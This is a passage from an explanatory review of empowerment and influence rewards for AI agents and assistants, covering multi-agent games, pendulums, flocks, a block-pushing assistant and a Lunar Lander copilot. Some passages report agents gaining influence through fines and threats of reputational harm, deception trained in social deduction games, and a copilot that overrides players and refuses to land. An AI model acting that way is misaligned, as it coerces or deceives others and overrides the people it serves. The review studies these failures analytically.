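Joint empowerment measures how much all the agents together could affect the next state of the world. In a driving simulator with three cars, rewarding it cut collisions from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% among obstacles. Joint empowerment doesn't depend on which agent has the control, so in principle one agent could have all of it. That was less of a risk in the simulator, because each car could steer only itself and all of them needed room to manoeuvre.

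In the 2022 experiments, potential influence helped in the hardest task but hurt in the simplest. Compared with MADDPG, the social influence reward at least doubled the listener's average distance from the target in all three tasks, to 0.72, 0.95 and 1.08. Van der Heiden and colleagues attribute this to agents having to keep varying their actions to earn the reward. However, their social influence agents also trained without MADDPG's shared information, so the reward may not be the only cause.

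Either influence reward gives the speaker the same credit for steering the listener into obstacles as for steering it around them. Only the shared task reward discourages collisions, because the speaker also loses points when the listener crashes. This works only if the task reward penalizes the harm and has enough weight.

### When the partner can't ignore the actor

In Cleanup and Harvest, agents have separate rewards, so an actor doesn't automatically lose when a partner does. The partner can't ignore a fine the way it can ignore a symbol. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence through actions may be uncooperative, even though it increased cooperation in their experiments.

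Fines could let an actor gain influence while losing few points itself. Suppose a partner has learned that approaching the orchard while the actor is on guard brings a 50-point fine one time in ten. That is an average loss of 5 points per approach, so the partner will stay away unless it expects to pick more than five apples. The actor loses 1 point each time it fires, but rarely has to fire once the partner stays away. If the partner approaches only when the actor isn't on guard, the influence reward counts this just like a response to a helpful signal.

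A reward for the partner's empowerment would not necessarily prevent this. If empowerment is measured over the partner's later position, a fine doesn't reduce it, because the partner can still walk into the orchard and pay. In the version of Cleanup described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the beam also removes its target from the game for 25 steps. A credible threat to use it would reduce the number of places the partner can reach, which would lower the reward.

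*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes a more realistic setting for testing coercion between AI agents. One agent can set a deadline for submitting research and file formal delay reports against another, and enough reports trigger a review of the other agent's role. The first agent can also threaten a named person's reputation. The tool descriptions resemble those of ordinary tools, so they don't prompt the agent to use the tools coercively. The researchers concede that an agent would not normally have this much authority.

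### When interests conflict

A signal can also hurt the actor. In the coin game from the previous section, the actor wins if the coins match. Suppose it chooses heads or tails at random and shows its coin first. The partner can then always show the opposite side. If it does, the actor has 1 bit of influence over the partner's action but loses every round.

If their interests conflict, an actor would do better to hide its choice or mislead its partner, and the partner would do better to ignore the actor's claims. Jaques and colleagues cite a classic result in economics that agents communicate less information as their interests diverge. Signals can still be useful in the games they study because all the agents gain if apples keep growing.

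In social deduction games, some players hide which side they are on and try to mislead the rest. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains language models for such games with separate rewards for working out hidden roles and for changing other players' public behaviour. It records which side wins, but doesn't use victory as the default training reward. The second reward can therefore encourage a player to change an opponent's mind by deception as well as honest argument.

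In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024), agents with conflicting interests respond to how others have affected their returns, so helping a co-player can bring help back. This method accounts for the benefit or harm to the other agent, which the action-based influence reward leaves out.

### Replications and the missing comparison

There is little independent evidence for the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, combined curiosity with empowerment in both games and found no conclusive evidence that intrinsic rewards changed the results. It used a different learning algorithm, PPO, which failed in Harvest, and did not tune the settings. This makes the thesis a weak test of the original result, but it gives some reason to doubt that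 the reward still helps under a different algorithm without careful tuning.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) compares published learning curves for Cleanup. Inequity aversion reached a score of about 250 within 160 million steps, while social influence reached 200 after 300 million. This comparison favours rewards that depend on what other agents receive, although the curves come from separate studies.

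Newer benchmarks also suggest that influence alone won't resolve the conflict of interest. *SocialJax* (2025) found that agents had to share some of their rewards to reach good outcomes in every game, and all of their rewards in an open version of Harvest. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested frontier models in more open-ended versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and no model fully resolved either dilemma. Some agents credited their own harvesting for a good score and overlooked the cleaning that had made it possible.

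When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the group's total reward, the total rose, but the apples were very unevenly divided. No Cleanup solution with a collective return above 20 gave every agent a return above zero. The total can therefore be high even when an agent that does the cleaning gets nothing.

No published study appears to compare an influence reward directly with a partner's-empowerment reward in a mixed-motive game. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two in principle, noting that social influence rewards an agent for affecting others whether or not they benefit, while their own method lets the designer choose whose empowerment to maximize. They leave it to future work to use empowerment to measure influence over others.

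In a small experiment by Jaques and colleagues, one agent is trapped in a box, and another can either let it out or eat from an unlimited supply of apples. An agent with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, while an ordinary A3C agent never did. But a reward for increasing the partner's empowerment would also favour opening the box, so comparing the two rewards requires a game in which they favour different actions.

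A game could distinguish the two rewards if it let the actor close the box again, or influence the partner without giving it more control. In Cleanup, the partner's later state would also have to include apples, because cleaning the river doesn't change where the partner can walk. Otherwise, an actor rewarded for the partner's empowerment might keep out of the partner's way and never clean the river.

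## Two joined pendulums and a flock: when one agent's control costs another's

The influence rewards in Cleanup and Harvest gave agents a reason to affect one another. An agent rewarded only for its own empowerment has no such reason, but it can still reduce or increase others' control. Shah and colleagues simulated both outcomes, first with two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon and then with flocks of 100 and 125 agents.

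### How one agent's pushes become another's noise

Their method estimates how much information each agent's pushes could carry to its own later state while the other agents push too. The calculation has four steps:

1. Work out how a small push by each agent, at each moment up to the horizon, would change every agent's later state. An agent's effect on its own state is its signal, and its effect on anyone else's is interference.
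2. Give each agent a limited budget of pushes and some starting mix of them.
3. Take one agent and hold the others' mixes fixed. Add their interference to the agent's sensor noise, and find the mix of its own pushes that gets the most information through. This is the agent's best response.
4. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round until no mix changes.

The mixes then form a Nash equilibrium. Under certain conditions, the rounds lead to the same one from any starting point.

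The third step uses a technique called water-filling. Suppose an agent has a budget of 4 units to divide between pushing in two directions, with noise levels of 1 and 3. It does best by putting 3 units into the quieter direction and 1 into the noisier. Noise plus push then totals 4 in each direction, like water settling to one level over an uneven floor. This split gives 1.21 bits, compared with 1.16 for an even split. If another agent starts pushing harder in the quiet direction, the best split changes, so one round may not be enough.

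In both experiments, an agent's later state is a single angle. The best response is then to put the whole budget into the pattern of pushes that moves this angle furthest, whatever the others do. The others still affect how many bits get through:

$$\mathcal{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{\text{own effect}}{\text{sensor noise}+\text{others' effect}}\right)$$

Effects are measured as variances, so an agent that pushes twice as hard has four times the effect. Suppose the sensor noise is 1, each agent's effect on its own angle is 15, and a quarter of each agent's effect reaches the other. An agent alone would have 2 bits of control. Two equally strong agents would have 1.03 bits each. If one of them then pushed twice as hard, its control would rise to 1.88 bits and the other's would fall to 0.48.

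Unlike the bits in the eight rooms or the rewards in a constant-sum game, these figures have no fixed total, because each agent has its own later state. Their total is 2.06 bits when the agents are equally strong and 2.36 when one is stronger. The stronger agent also lowers the other's figure without moving, because the mixes describe what each agent could do.

### The pendulums

Each pendulum has a motor at its hinge, and a tendon joins the two tips. An agent's empowerment depends on how well it could control its own angle over the next 1.3 seconds, divided into steps of a hundredth of a second.

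An agent with this reward tries to stand upright. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) explain why for a similar system, a pole hinged to a cart, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. The upright position is unstable, so small differences in the agent's actions grow into large differences in the pole's later position. Near the bottom, gravity pulls the pole back and keeps those differences small. For a frictionless pendulum with a one-metre rod, a small push near the top changes the angle 1.3 seconds later about 37 times as much as the same push near the bottom.

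Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of both motors and recorded which pendulums stood up, counting a pendulum as upright if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical. When both agents maximized their own empowerment and one was much stronger, the stronger one tended to reach the top and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one down. When their strengths were similar, both could stand, and each usually had high empowerment, but less than a dominant agent. No agent with less than about 0.5 units of torque stood up.

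The stronger agent holds the weaker one down as a side effect of balancing itself, not because it is rewarded for doing so. The dungeon enemy, by contrast, blocked the player because it lost points for the player's empowerment. The paper calls it cooperation when both agents stand upright, but this is also a side effect, since neither is rewarded for the other's empowerment.

Next, the right-hand agent maximized the left-hand agent's empowerment, while the left-hand agent kept maximizing its own. The left-hand agent could now stand up across a much wider range of strengths than before, and giving the helper more torque widened the range further. So the same strength that let one agent dominate the other also made it a better helper. A stronger helper could in principle interfere more too, but in these runs its help outweighed any added interference.

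This comparison is cleaner than the one between the dungeon companion and the dungeon enemy, which differed in their weights, horizons and surroundings. Here the bodies and the tendon stay the same, and only the helper's reward changes. But it doesn't show whether the weaker agent becomes dependent on the helper. Balancing a pendulum at the top takes much less torque than swinging it up, so a weak agent might need help only with the swing, or it might fall as soon as the helper stopped. Removing the helper once both agents had settled would show which happens.

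Shah and colleagues reward only control over an agent's own state and leave influence over others for later, so the pendulums don't show what an agent rewarded for influence would do. Such an agent might well lift its partner too, since a pendulum near the top responds strongly to a pull on the tendon as well as to its own motor. With the partner raised, an agent rewarded for the partner's empowerment would try to keep its own pulls from overpowering the partner's motor, while an agent rewarded for influence would gain if that motor were weak.

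### The flocks

The second experiment uses a standard model of flocking that the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published in 1995. Every agent moves at a constant speed and tends to turn toward the average direction of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues also let each agent control its own turning, and treated its direction of travel as its later state.

Without this extra control, the 125 agents soon all moved in the same direction, and their average empowerment fell steadily. An agent in an aligned flock can turn aside, but its neighbours pull it back into line.

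When every agent maximized its own empowerment, the agents never aligned in one direction, and average empowerment stayed much higher. They started out in random directions, formed thin strands, and then formed a band with two streams moving in opposite directions. A common measure of order in flocks is the length of the average direction vector, which is 1 if all agents move the same way. Here it stayed near 0 because the two streams cancelled out, although the flock was far from random.

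Nobody programmed the streams, and no agent could affect the whole flock directly. Agents less than 1.76 units apart affected each other about 730 times as strongly, on average, as agents 1.76 to 3.52 units apart.

In a flock of 100 agents, one became the leader and maximized its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximized the leader's. The leader's empowerment rose. The other agents lined up with one another, and the leader moved in the opposite direction.

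This looks odd for a leader, but the pendulums may explain it. The neighbours' pull affects an agent's direction much as gravity affects a pendulum. An agent moving with the flock is like a pendulum hanging down, and an agent moving directly against it is like one standing upright, because the slightest turn to either side grows. The pull is strongest when all the neighbours move in the same direction, so the leader has the most control over its direction when the followers give up control over theirs.

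If this is right, an agent that takes the leader's position keeps others from taking it, because agents can't all move against everyone else. Two opposing streams are a compromise in which each agent has some neighbours moving against it. The followers' loss shows that an actor that faithfully increases one agent's empowerment can reduce that of many others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that trained assistants can cause similar losses to third parties.

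The result depends on what counts as the later state. Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one simulated by Charlesworth and Turner in 2019, in which each agent tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction. An agent gets more varied views of a flock by staying with it, but loses control over its own direction when the flock aligns.

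### What makes options rivalrous

Agents compete for control when their actions affect the same variable. Clements and Polani, in *Empowerment as a Generic Utility Function for Agents*, simulated a simplified game of Ultimate Frisbee between two teams of two players on a 20 × 20 grid. In three steps, a player away from the disc can reach 25 squares, which gives 4.64 bits of empowerment. A player holding the disc can throw it to any of 399 other squares, which gives 8.64 bits. Players therefore picked up the disc and, because only one player can hold it, intercepted the other team's passes when they could. An interception moves those options from one team to the other. The simulation had no goals to score and no reward for winning.

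Food can be a shared variable as well. In *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014), three agents maximized their own empowerment while living off one food stock that held at most 12 units. Each meal used up 2 units, and an agent that missed two meals in a row died. If the stock grew fast enough for everyone to eat every round, agents that looked more than one step ahead and expected the others to eat constantly also ate constantly. When food was slightly scarce, these agents preferred a fuller stock, because the others' eating would otherwise leave them with fewer options. Agents that expected the others to eat only half the time ate when the stock was high and saved when it was low, and they started saving earlier if they looked further ahead.

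Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment can therefore lead it to spare a shared resource, as long as it can foresee needing the resource itself. Under severe scarcity, agents that expected the others to eat only half the time started saving immediately if they looked more than three steps ahead. But some agents that looked only one step ahead and expected the others to eat constantly had no preference between eating and starving, because they expected to have no control either way.

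Agents can compete for space even when it contains nothing else to compete for. The two agents in the corridor had less joint control the closer together they were, provided they could also stand still. Harris, using a related measure of power, put two agents with unrelated goals on a grid and found that their power conflicted more when they were forbidden to share a square.

The tendon pulls on both pendulums, but a strong agent can overcome a weak one's pull and still balance, while the weak one may not. If the agents are similar in strength, both may be able to balance with the same tendon. So a physical connection alone doesn't determine whether one agent's options limit the other's, and a designer who tests only evenly matched agents could miss that a stronger agent can dominate a weaker one.

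A strong agent may also gain if the others give way. Belikov considers an agent that keeps playing with one easily controlled object, and suggests that other agents might break this habit by disturbing the agent or competing for the object. But this can fail if the others behave predictably or submissively, since the agent's empowerment can then stay high. Similarly, an agent trained with the influence reward gains from a partner that obeys, although here the agent gains because the others don't disturb it, and it doesn't need to control what they do.

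With a different intrinsic reward, an agent can benefit from a partner's unpredictability. In another simulation by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, an agent can use a lever to open or close a fence that restricts its randomly moving pet. The agent's reward counts the variety of its own actions and, with an adjustable weight, the unpredictability of what happens next, including where the pet goes. With no weight on that unpredictability, the fence was open about half the time, and the pet mostly stayed on the side where it started. With equal weights on both, the agent left the fence open almost all the time, giving up the variety of actions it would have gained by using the lever.

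The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism. The pet gets more freedom, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on whether the pet has any control over where it goes. The agent would get the same reward if a machine threw the pet around at random. If the agent instead maximized its own empowerment, and its later state included the pet, the pet's wandering would be noise, and closing the fence would reduce it.

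### When both agents can gain

Agents don't need to compete if their actions affect separate variables, as with the gate in the eight-room building. Capdepuy and colleagues call such a pair non-interfering, and coordinating their actions can only reduce the total. The two agents in the corridor are non-interfering when they are two tiles apart.

Agents might also separate their variables themselves. Belikov suggests that two agents might tacitly agree that each keeps its own toy. This would end the competition but also remove the disturbance that was supposed to stop each from playing with one toy forever.

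Control is also less rivalrous when another agent makes new states reachable. The frisbee players passed to their teammates because Clements and Polani counted the states that the whole team could reach. A team can reach more states when a teammate can catch the disc and throw it again than when the disc is lying on the ground. The teams compete for the disc while teammates share it, partly because of the rules of the game and partly because of whose options the researchers counted.

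In their 2007 paper, Capdepuy and colleagues asked when two agents benefit from each other's presence. They put two L-shaped agents on an 8 × 8 grid whose opposite edges were joined, and varied the agents' size and how much each could sense of the other's position. Empowerment rose only if the agents could both collide and sense each other. Under those conditions, more sensing always increased empowerment. Larger bodies also increased it up to a point, after which the agents blocked each other too often.

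Obstruction can increase control here because the paper uses a version of empowerment in which the agent can't take its starting position into account. On a grid without edges, an agent that starts from a random square and steps left ends up on a random square, exactly as if it had stepped right. Its final position therefore doesn't reveal its move, and its empowerment is 0 however freely it can walk. Collisions make some arrangements of the two bodies more likely after one move than after another, so the arrangement gives some information about the move. The resulting values were tiny, below 0.02 bits. An agent that knew where it started would have nearly all its control without a companion, and collisions would mostly reduce that control. The experiment therefore shows that company can make an agent's actions easier to detect, which is weaker evidence for a drive to collaborate than the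 paper suggests.

The 2007 paper then simulated 1,000 agents that each maximized their own empowerment on a larger grid. Each agent could sense only how many others were in the 7 × 7 square around it, and moved toward the counts that had given agents the most control in earlier rounds. The crowd's movements therefore changed the statistics that guided its later movements. The agents formed dense clusters, some with a ring of agents around them like a membrane. Empowerment sometimes rose sharply as a structure formed, but the structures didn't last. Because these agents sensed only crowding, each had a selfish reason to join a crowd. Even so, average empowerment stayed below 0.01 bits.

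Two agents can gain more control over a shared variable by coordinating. One example from Capdepuy and colleagues works like a lamp with two switches. The lamp is on if both agents choose "on" and off if both choose "off". If they disagree, it comes on at random half the time. Agents that choose independently have at most 0.5 bits of joint control over the lamp, because they often disagree. If they always make the same choice, they have 1 bit. Agents one tile apart in the corridor gain less, going from 2.92 bits to 3. In a numerical search of small examples like the lamp, coordination at most doubled the agents' joint control.

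They suggest that agents maximizing their own empowerment might therefore start coordinating spontaneously. Their calculations cover only a single step and assume the agents already have a common signal to coordinate by. Real agents would have to establish that signal through the same environment, which would use up some of their control.

Coordination may also increase the pair's total control without increasing each agent's. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that coordination adds nothing to the total once you leave out what the agents' common signal already reveals. With the lamp, somebody or something has to decide whether both agents choose "on" or "off". If one agent always decides and the other always follows, the pair fully controls the lamp, but the follower has no say in whether it is on.

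## An assistant that clears the way without knowing the goal

The helper pendulum raised the empowerment of another program. In 2020, Du and colleagues tried a similar reward for an assistant that helped people. As far as they knew, they were the first to successfully use empowerment to assist real users. Volunteers also controlled simulated pedestrians around van der Heiden's robot that year, but the robot only had to stay out of their way, not help them with a task.

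Researchers usually built assistants around goal inference, in which the assistant guesses a person's goal from their behaviour and then helps them achieve it. Du and colleagues illustrate the risk of a wrong guess with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens it. A robot that raises the person's empowerment would open both B and C. With only B open, the person can be in one of two places, which is 1 bit of empowerment, and opening C as well raises that to three places, or 1.58 bits. Door A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C, so opening either adds nothing.

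The assistant is also meant to let the person remain the one who acts. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person through. This assistant clears the path, but the reward doesn't require that. A robot that carried people wherever they asked, like the obedient driver in the eight-room building, would score as well as one that cleared the way.

### The reward and a cheap substitute

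The assistant's reward has two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

Here *s*ₐ is the assistant's state and *s*ₕ is the person's. The first part covers things that matter whatever the person wants, such as avoiding collisions. The second part is the person's empowerment times a weight *c* that the designer chooses.

Computing empowerment was too slow for an assistant that had to learn while someone was using it, so Du and colleagues used the variance of simulated end states instead. For a pendulum, a map of this variance looked much like the known map of empowerment, and the variance was highest at the upright position.

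But variance measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. Someone who can reach only two spots, 10 metres apart, has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 25. Someone who can reach eight spots, each a metre from the next, has 3 bits and a variance of 5.25. The substitute would therefore rank the first person higher.

Some of the spread can come from chance, so a high value of the substitute can also reflect danger rather than freedom. A reviewer of Du and colleagues' paper gave the example of a wheelchair designed to empower its occupant, which might choose jaywalking over a pedestrian crossing because jaywalking has many more possible outcomes.

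### Blocks around a simulated person

The first experiment compared empowerment with goal inference on a small grid. A simulated person heads straight for a goal square, but blocks too heavy for the person to move are in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal, and it can push a block into any free neighbouring square.

The goal-inference assistant kept a probability for each candidate goal and updated it after every action by the person. The empowerment assistant assumed only that the person could step into any free neighbouring square. Du and colleagues tested two layouts, running 100 trials with random goals in each. Two blocks shut the person into a corner in the first layout, and four blocks surrounded the person in the centre in the second. A trial failed if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

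| Assistant | Corner: success | Corner: steps | Centre: success | Centre: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Variance substitute | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
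| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and included the true goal. It always succeeded, and in the centre it needed about half as many steps. When the list was very long or left out the true goal, it failed in about half of the trials in the centre.

The step counts leave out failed trials, which makes goal inference look better than it was. Its average of 2.27 steps with the long list covers only the half of the trials that succeeded. If each failure counted as 1,000 steps, the average would be about 501.

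Which method is better overall depends on how often the list omits the true goal and how long a failure lasts. If a failure lasts 1,000 steps, empowerment is better on the figures for the centre when a two-candidate list omits the true goal in more than about 1 in 200 trials. If somebody stepped in to help after 20 steps, empowerment would be better only if the list were wrong in more than one in four.

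### A block on the goal

The failures happened when the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block onto it. The person then walked up to the block and waited. The assistant learned nothing more from the waiting, so both stayed where they were until time ran out.

In the usual form of goal inference, the assistant multiplies each candidate goal's probability by how likely the person's latest action would be under that goal, then rescales. If the assistant's model treats waiting as equally likely under every goal, waiting never changes the probabilities. But people don't normally stop beside a block for no reason. A better model would treat the wait as strong evidence that the goal is under the block, at least if that square is one of the candidates. So the deadlock shows a weakness in this model of the person more than in goal inference generally.

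An empowerment assistant doesn't get stuck this way, because moving a block next to the person frees a square they could step onto. That raises their empowerment whether or not the goal is under the block. Du and colleagues note that switching to empowerment at that moment would have rescued the failed trials, and they suggest combining the two methods. Their variance substitute did occasionally leave a block on the goal, which explains its 99% in the corner.

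The grid also suits empowerment because the person always wants to reach some square, so having more reachable squares gives them a better chance of reaching the right one. A post titled *empowerment assistance* (2025) observes that blocks around a person are a trap only if the person wants to leave. Moving the blocks achieves nothing for someone who is happy to stay.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the experiment on more crowded grids, with five, seven and ten blocks. Du and colleagues' method did worse than moving blocks at random, and their goal-inference assistant also failed. Later empowerment methods therefore replaced the simulated random actions with learned estimates.

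Goal inference has improved too. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work of this kind. The assistant learns to predict the person's actions and the likely reward, and uses these predictions to search for a good next move. A simulated builder completed 70.8% of a house alone, using 200 block placements and removals, and 79.8% with the assistant, using 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

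A large number of possible goals is therefore no longer a good general argument against goal inference. Most of those 10⁴⁰⁰ plans are very unlikely from the start because houses resemble one another. The players could also undo the assistant's mistakes. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, and after the player broke one extra block, the assistant removed the rest. The person on the grid could not undo the assistant's mistakes because the blocks were too heavy to move.

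People still get annoyed when an assistant guesses their goal wrong. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 11 of 12 users preferred a new goal-inference method for controlling a robot, and they complained that a rival method "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

For the test with real users, Du and colleagues chose Lunar Lander, a computer game that most people find very hard. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a small craft between two flags, and loses by crashing, flying off the screen or running out of time. An assistant called a copilot helps fly the craft. It has no information about where the flags are, but it has a record of the player's last 20 inputs.

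The way of sharing the controls comes from Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each moment, the copilot does the following:

1. It estimates how much reward would follow from each of the six possible actions.
2. It discards the actions that fall too far below the best one.
3. Of those left, it carries out the action closest to what the player asked for.

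A tolerance between 0 and 1 sets how much worse than the best action an allowed action can be. If the worst action is worth 0 points and the best 10, a tolerance of 0.6 allows any action worth at least 4. With a tolerance of 0 the copilot always does what it thinks best, and with 1 it always obeys.

Twelve people tried this copilot in 2018. They landed more often and crashed less than when flying alone, but they found that it stabilized the craft too aggressively, which slowed their descent. The copilot's reward penalized speed and tilt but had no empowerment term.

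Du and colleagues added the empowerment term. From each state, they simulated ten short flights with random actions and used the variance of the lander's final positions as the bonus. They tried weights from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best. They first tested the copilots on simulated pilots with different faults, which landed successfully this often:

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Ordinary copilot | Copilot with bonus |
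|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Uses only the side thrusters | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that pressed wrong keys, whose performance the ordinary copilot made slightly worse. The bonus made no real difference to the slow pilot.

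After 25 practice games, 20 people each played 50 games with the ordinary copilot and 50 with the one that received the bonus, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first because improvement with practice could have skewed the comparison. The players landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the bonus copilot, a highly significant difference. In typical flights, the copilot with the bonus slowed the craft and kept it steady. The ordinary one sometimes took over and swung the craft away from where the player was steering.

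Everyone in this study flew with a copilot, so it doesn't show how much either copilot helped compared with none. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), eight people landed at the goal 14% of the time when flying alone and 68.2% of the time with a different copilot. The game's settings may differ between the studies, which makes comparing them risky, but this study's 17% may be little better than flying alone.

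Unlike the grid experiment, which compared empowerment with goal inference, the lander study added empowerment to a copilot that already learned goals indirectly. Both copilots received a reward for landing between the flags. Since they couldn't see the flags, they could earn it reliably only by working out from the player's inputs where the player was heading. A reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues remarked that this already looked like a mixture of the two approaches. The study shows that adding empowerment to this kind of copilot can make it more useful.

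### What the players felt

After playing, people rated a series of statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table paraphrases four of them. The last column corrects for the number of statements, because a long survey will often produce a few apparent differences by chance.

| Statement | With bonus | Ordinary | *p* | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player could control the craft well enough | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
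| Helpful inputs were frequently overruled | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| Some of the task became easier with the copilot | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The player did better with the copilot's help | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

After correction, only the difference in ratings for the statement about making the task easier is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Players felt more in control with the bonus, by just over a point on average, but this difference wasn't significant. With 20 people and a strict correction, the survey could easily have missed a real effect, so this result doesn't show that the two copilots felt the same.

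Even with the bonus, the average player leaned towards agreeing that the copilot often overrode useful controls. Their comments suggest this was because the copilot made the craft more stable but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters. Most players could make use of that trade-off. They landed twice as often, but achieved this partly by giving up control over individual movements.

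Other studies of shared control also find that help can reduce the feeling of control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people set how much a robot took over, and giving the robot more goal-directed autonomy lowered their sense of agency. The eight players in *Shared Autonomy with IDA* preferred a copilot that intervened selectively to one that was always active, and rated it higher for control and autonomy.

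### Why the copilot may refuse to land

When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. The player couldn't land at all.

A craft high above the ground can drift in any direction, so the ten simulated flights end far apart. When the craft is near the ground, more of them end on the surface close to the same spot. The craft can't go anywhere else after it lands, so every landing ends the bonuses.

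Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful landing earns 100 points and running out of time loses 100. The player is ready to land after 300 of the game's 1,000 steps, and the variance in the air is 1 at every step. If we ignore discounting, landing gains 200 points compared with hovering until time runs out, but gives up bonuses equal to 700 times the weight. The lost bonuses total only 0.7 points at a weight of 0.001, so the copilot helps the player land, but they total 700 points at a weight of 1, so it hovers. The copilot switches from helping to hovering at a weight of about 0.29.

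The researchers found a good weight by trying many and counting landings, which is possible in a game where everyone has the same aim. An assistant in someone's home would have no such count, and a weight that suits a person who is exploring could frustrate one who has made up their mind.

Hovering keeps every landing site available but prevents the player from landing at any of them. The same conflict arises whenever people give up options to get something they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday destination. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having a child for that reason.

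A longer horizon would sometimes solve the problem. If the craft had little fuel and the pilot could get out and explore, landing would leave more options than staying up until the fuel ran out. But a longer horizon helps only when a choice opens enough later options to make up for those it closes. In Lunar Lander, landing opens none because it ends the game, and some other things people want are also endpoints.

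A copilot can help people with different aims without an empowerment term. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), people used the same copilot to land and to fly to a random point in the air, and the copilot had no information about which task they were doing. They strongly preferred it to a placebo in both tasks.

### Whose control the bonus measures

On the grid, the person and the assistant are separate. The assistant pushes blocks, and the measure is based on where the person could go. In Lunar Lander, they both steer one craft, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that this couples their empowerment. The bonus measures how far the craft's possible end positions spread when its actions are random, regardless of whether those actions come from the player or the copilot.

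Suppose the craft can pass a rock on the left or the right, and the player presses one of two keys to choose. If the copilot always obeys, the player has 1 bit of control. If it picks a side at random half the time, the craft goes the player's way three times in four, and the player has 0.19 bits. If it always picks at random, the player has none. The bonus is the same in all three cases because the craft can still pass on either side.

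The hovering failure is the extreme case, in which the craft could go almost anywhere but the player can't make it go where they want. Calling the bonus "human empowerment" is therefore misleading for a shared device, unless something else ensures that the player's commands affect what it does. In this study, the control-sharing rule and the reward for landing ensured this. The higher landing rate is good evidence that a more manoeuvrable craft helped the players, but the bonus doesn't measure how much of the control was theirs.

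A measure of the player's own control has to start from the player's commands. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, did this for interfaces that turn signals such as eye movements or hand gestures into actions. If *x* is the user's command, *s* the state before it and *s*′ the state after it, their reward is

$$I(x;(s,s'))=I(s;x)+I(x;s'\mid s).$$

The last term is the user's influence over what happens next. On its own, it is the same for a normal keyboard and one with scrambled keys, because each key still produces exactly one letter. The same limitation applies to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' swapped interface. The term *I(s;x)* is meant to detect such scrambling, assuming that people who find an interface confusing give less consistent commands in the same situation.

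Reddy and colleagues checked the measure on 540,000 examples of people typing, steering simulated robots and playing games. Its average rank correlation with task success was 0.43, so it is a useful but rough guide. They then used it to train an interface from scratch for a distorted mouse. Within 30 minutes, 12 people were reaching their targets faster with it than with a random interface.

However, the added term brings back part of the problem for a copilot. A player who presses "left" whenever the craft is to the right of the flags gives very consistent commands, so *I(s;x)* could stay close to 1 bit even with the controls disconnected, at least until the player noticed and gave up. Only *I(x;s′ | s)* would fall to zero, so a designer would have to check that term separately to know whether the player is controlling the craft.

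## Later assistants trained to widen a partner's choices

The lunar-lander copilot received its bonus whenever the craft could end up in many places, regardless of who was steering. Two later methods made it possible to learn a reward for the partner's options in larger tasks. One counts the states the partner can reach, and the other measures how much the partner's own action changes what happens later.

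### Counting the states a partner can reach

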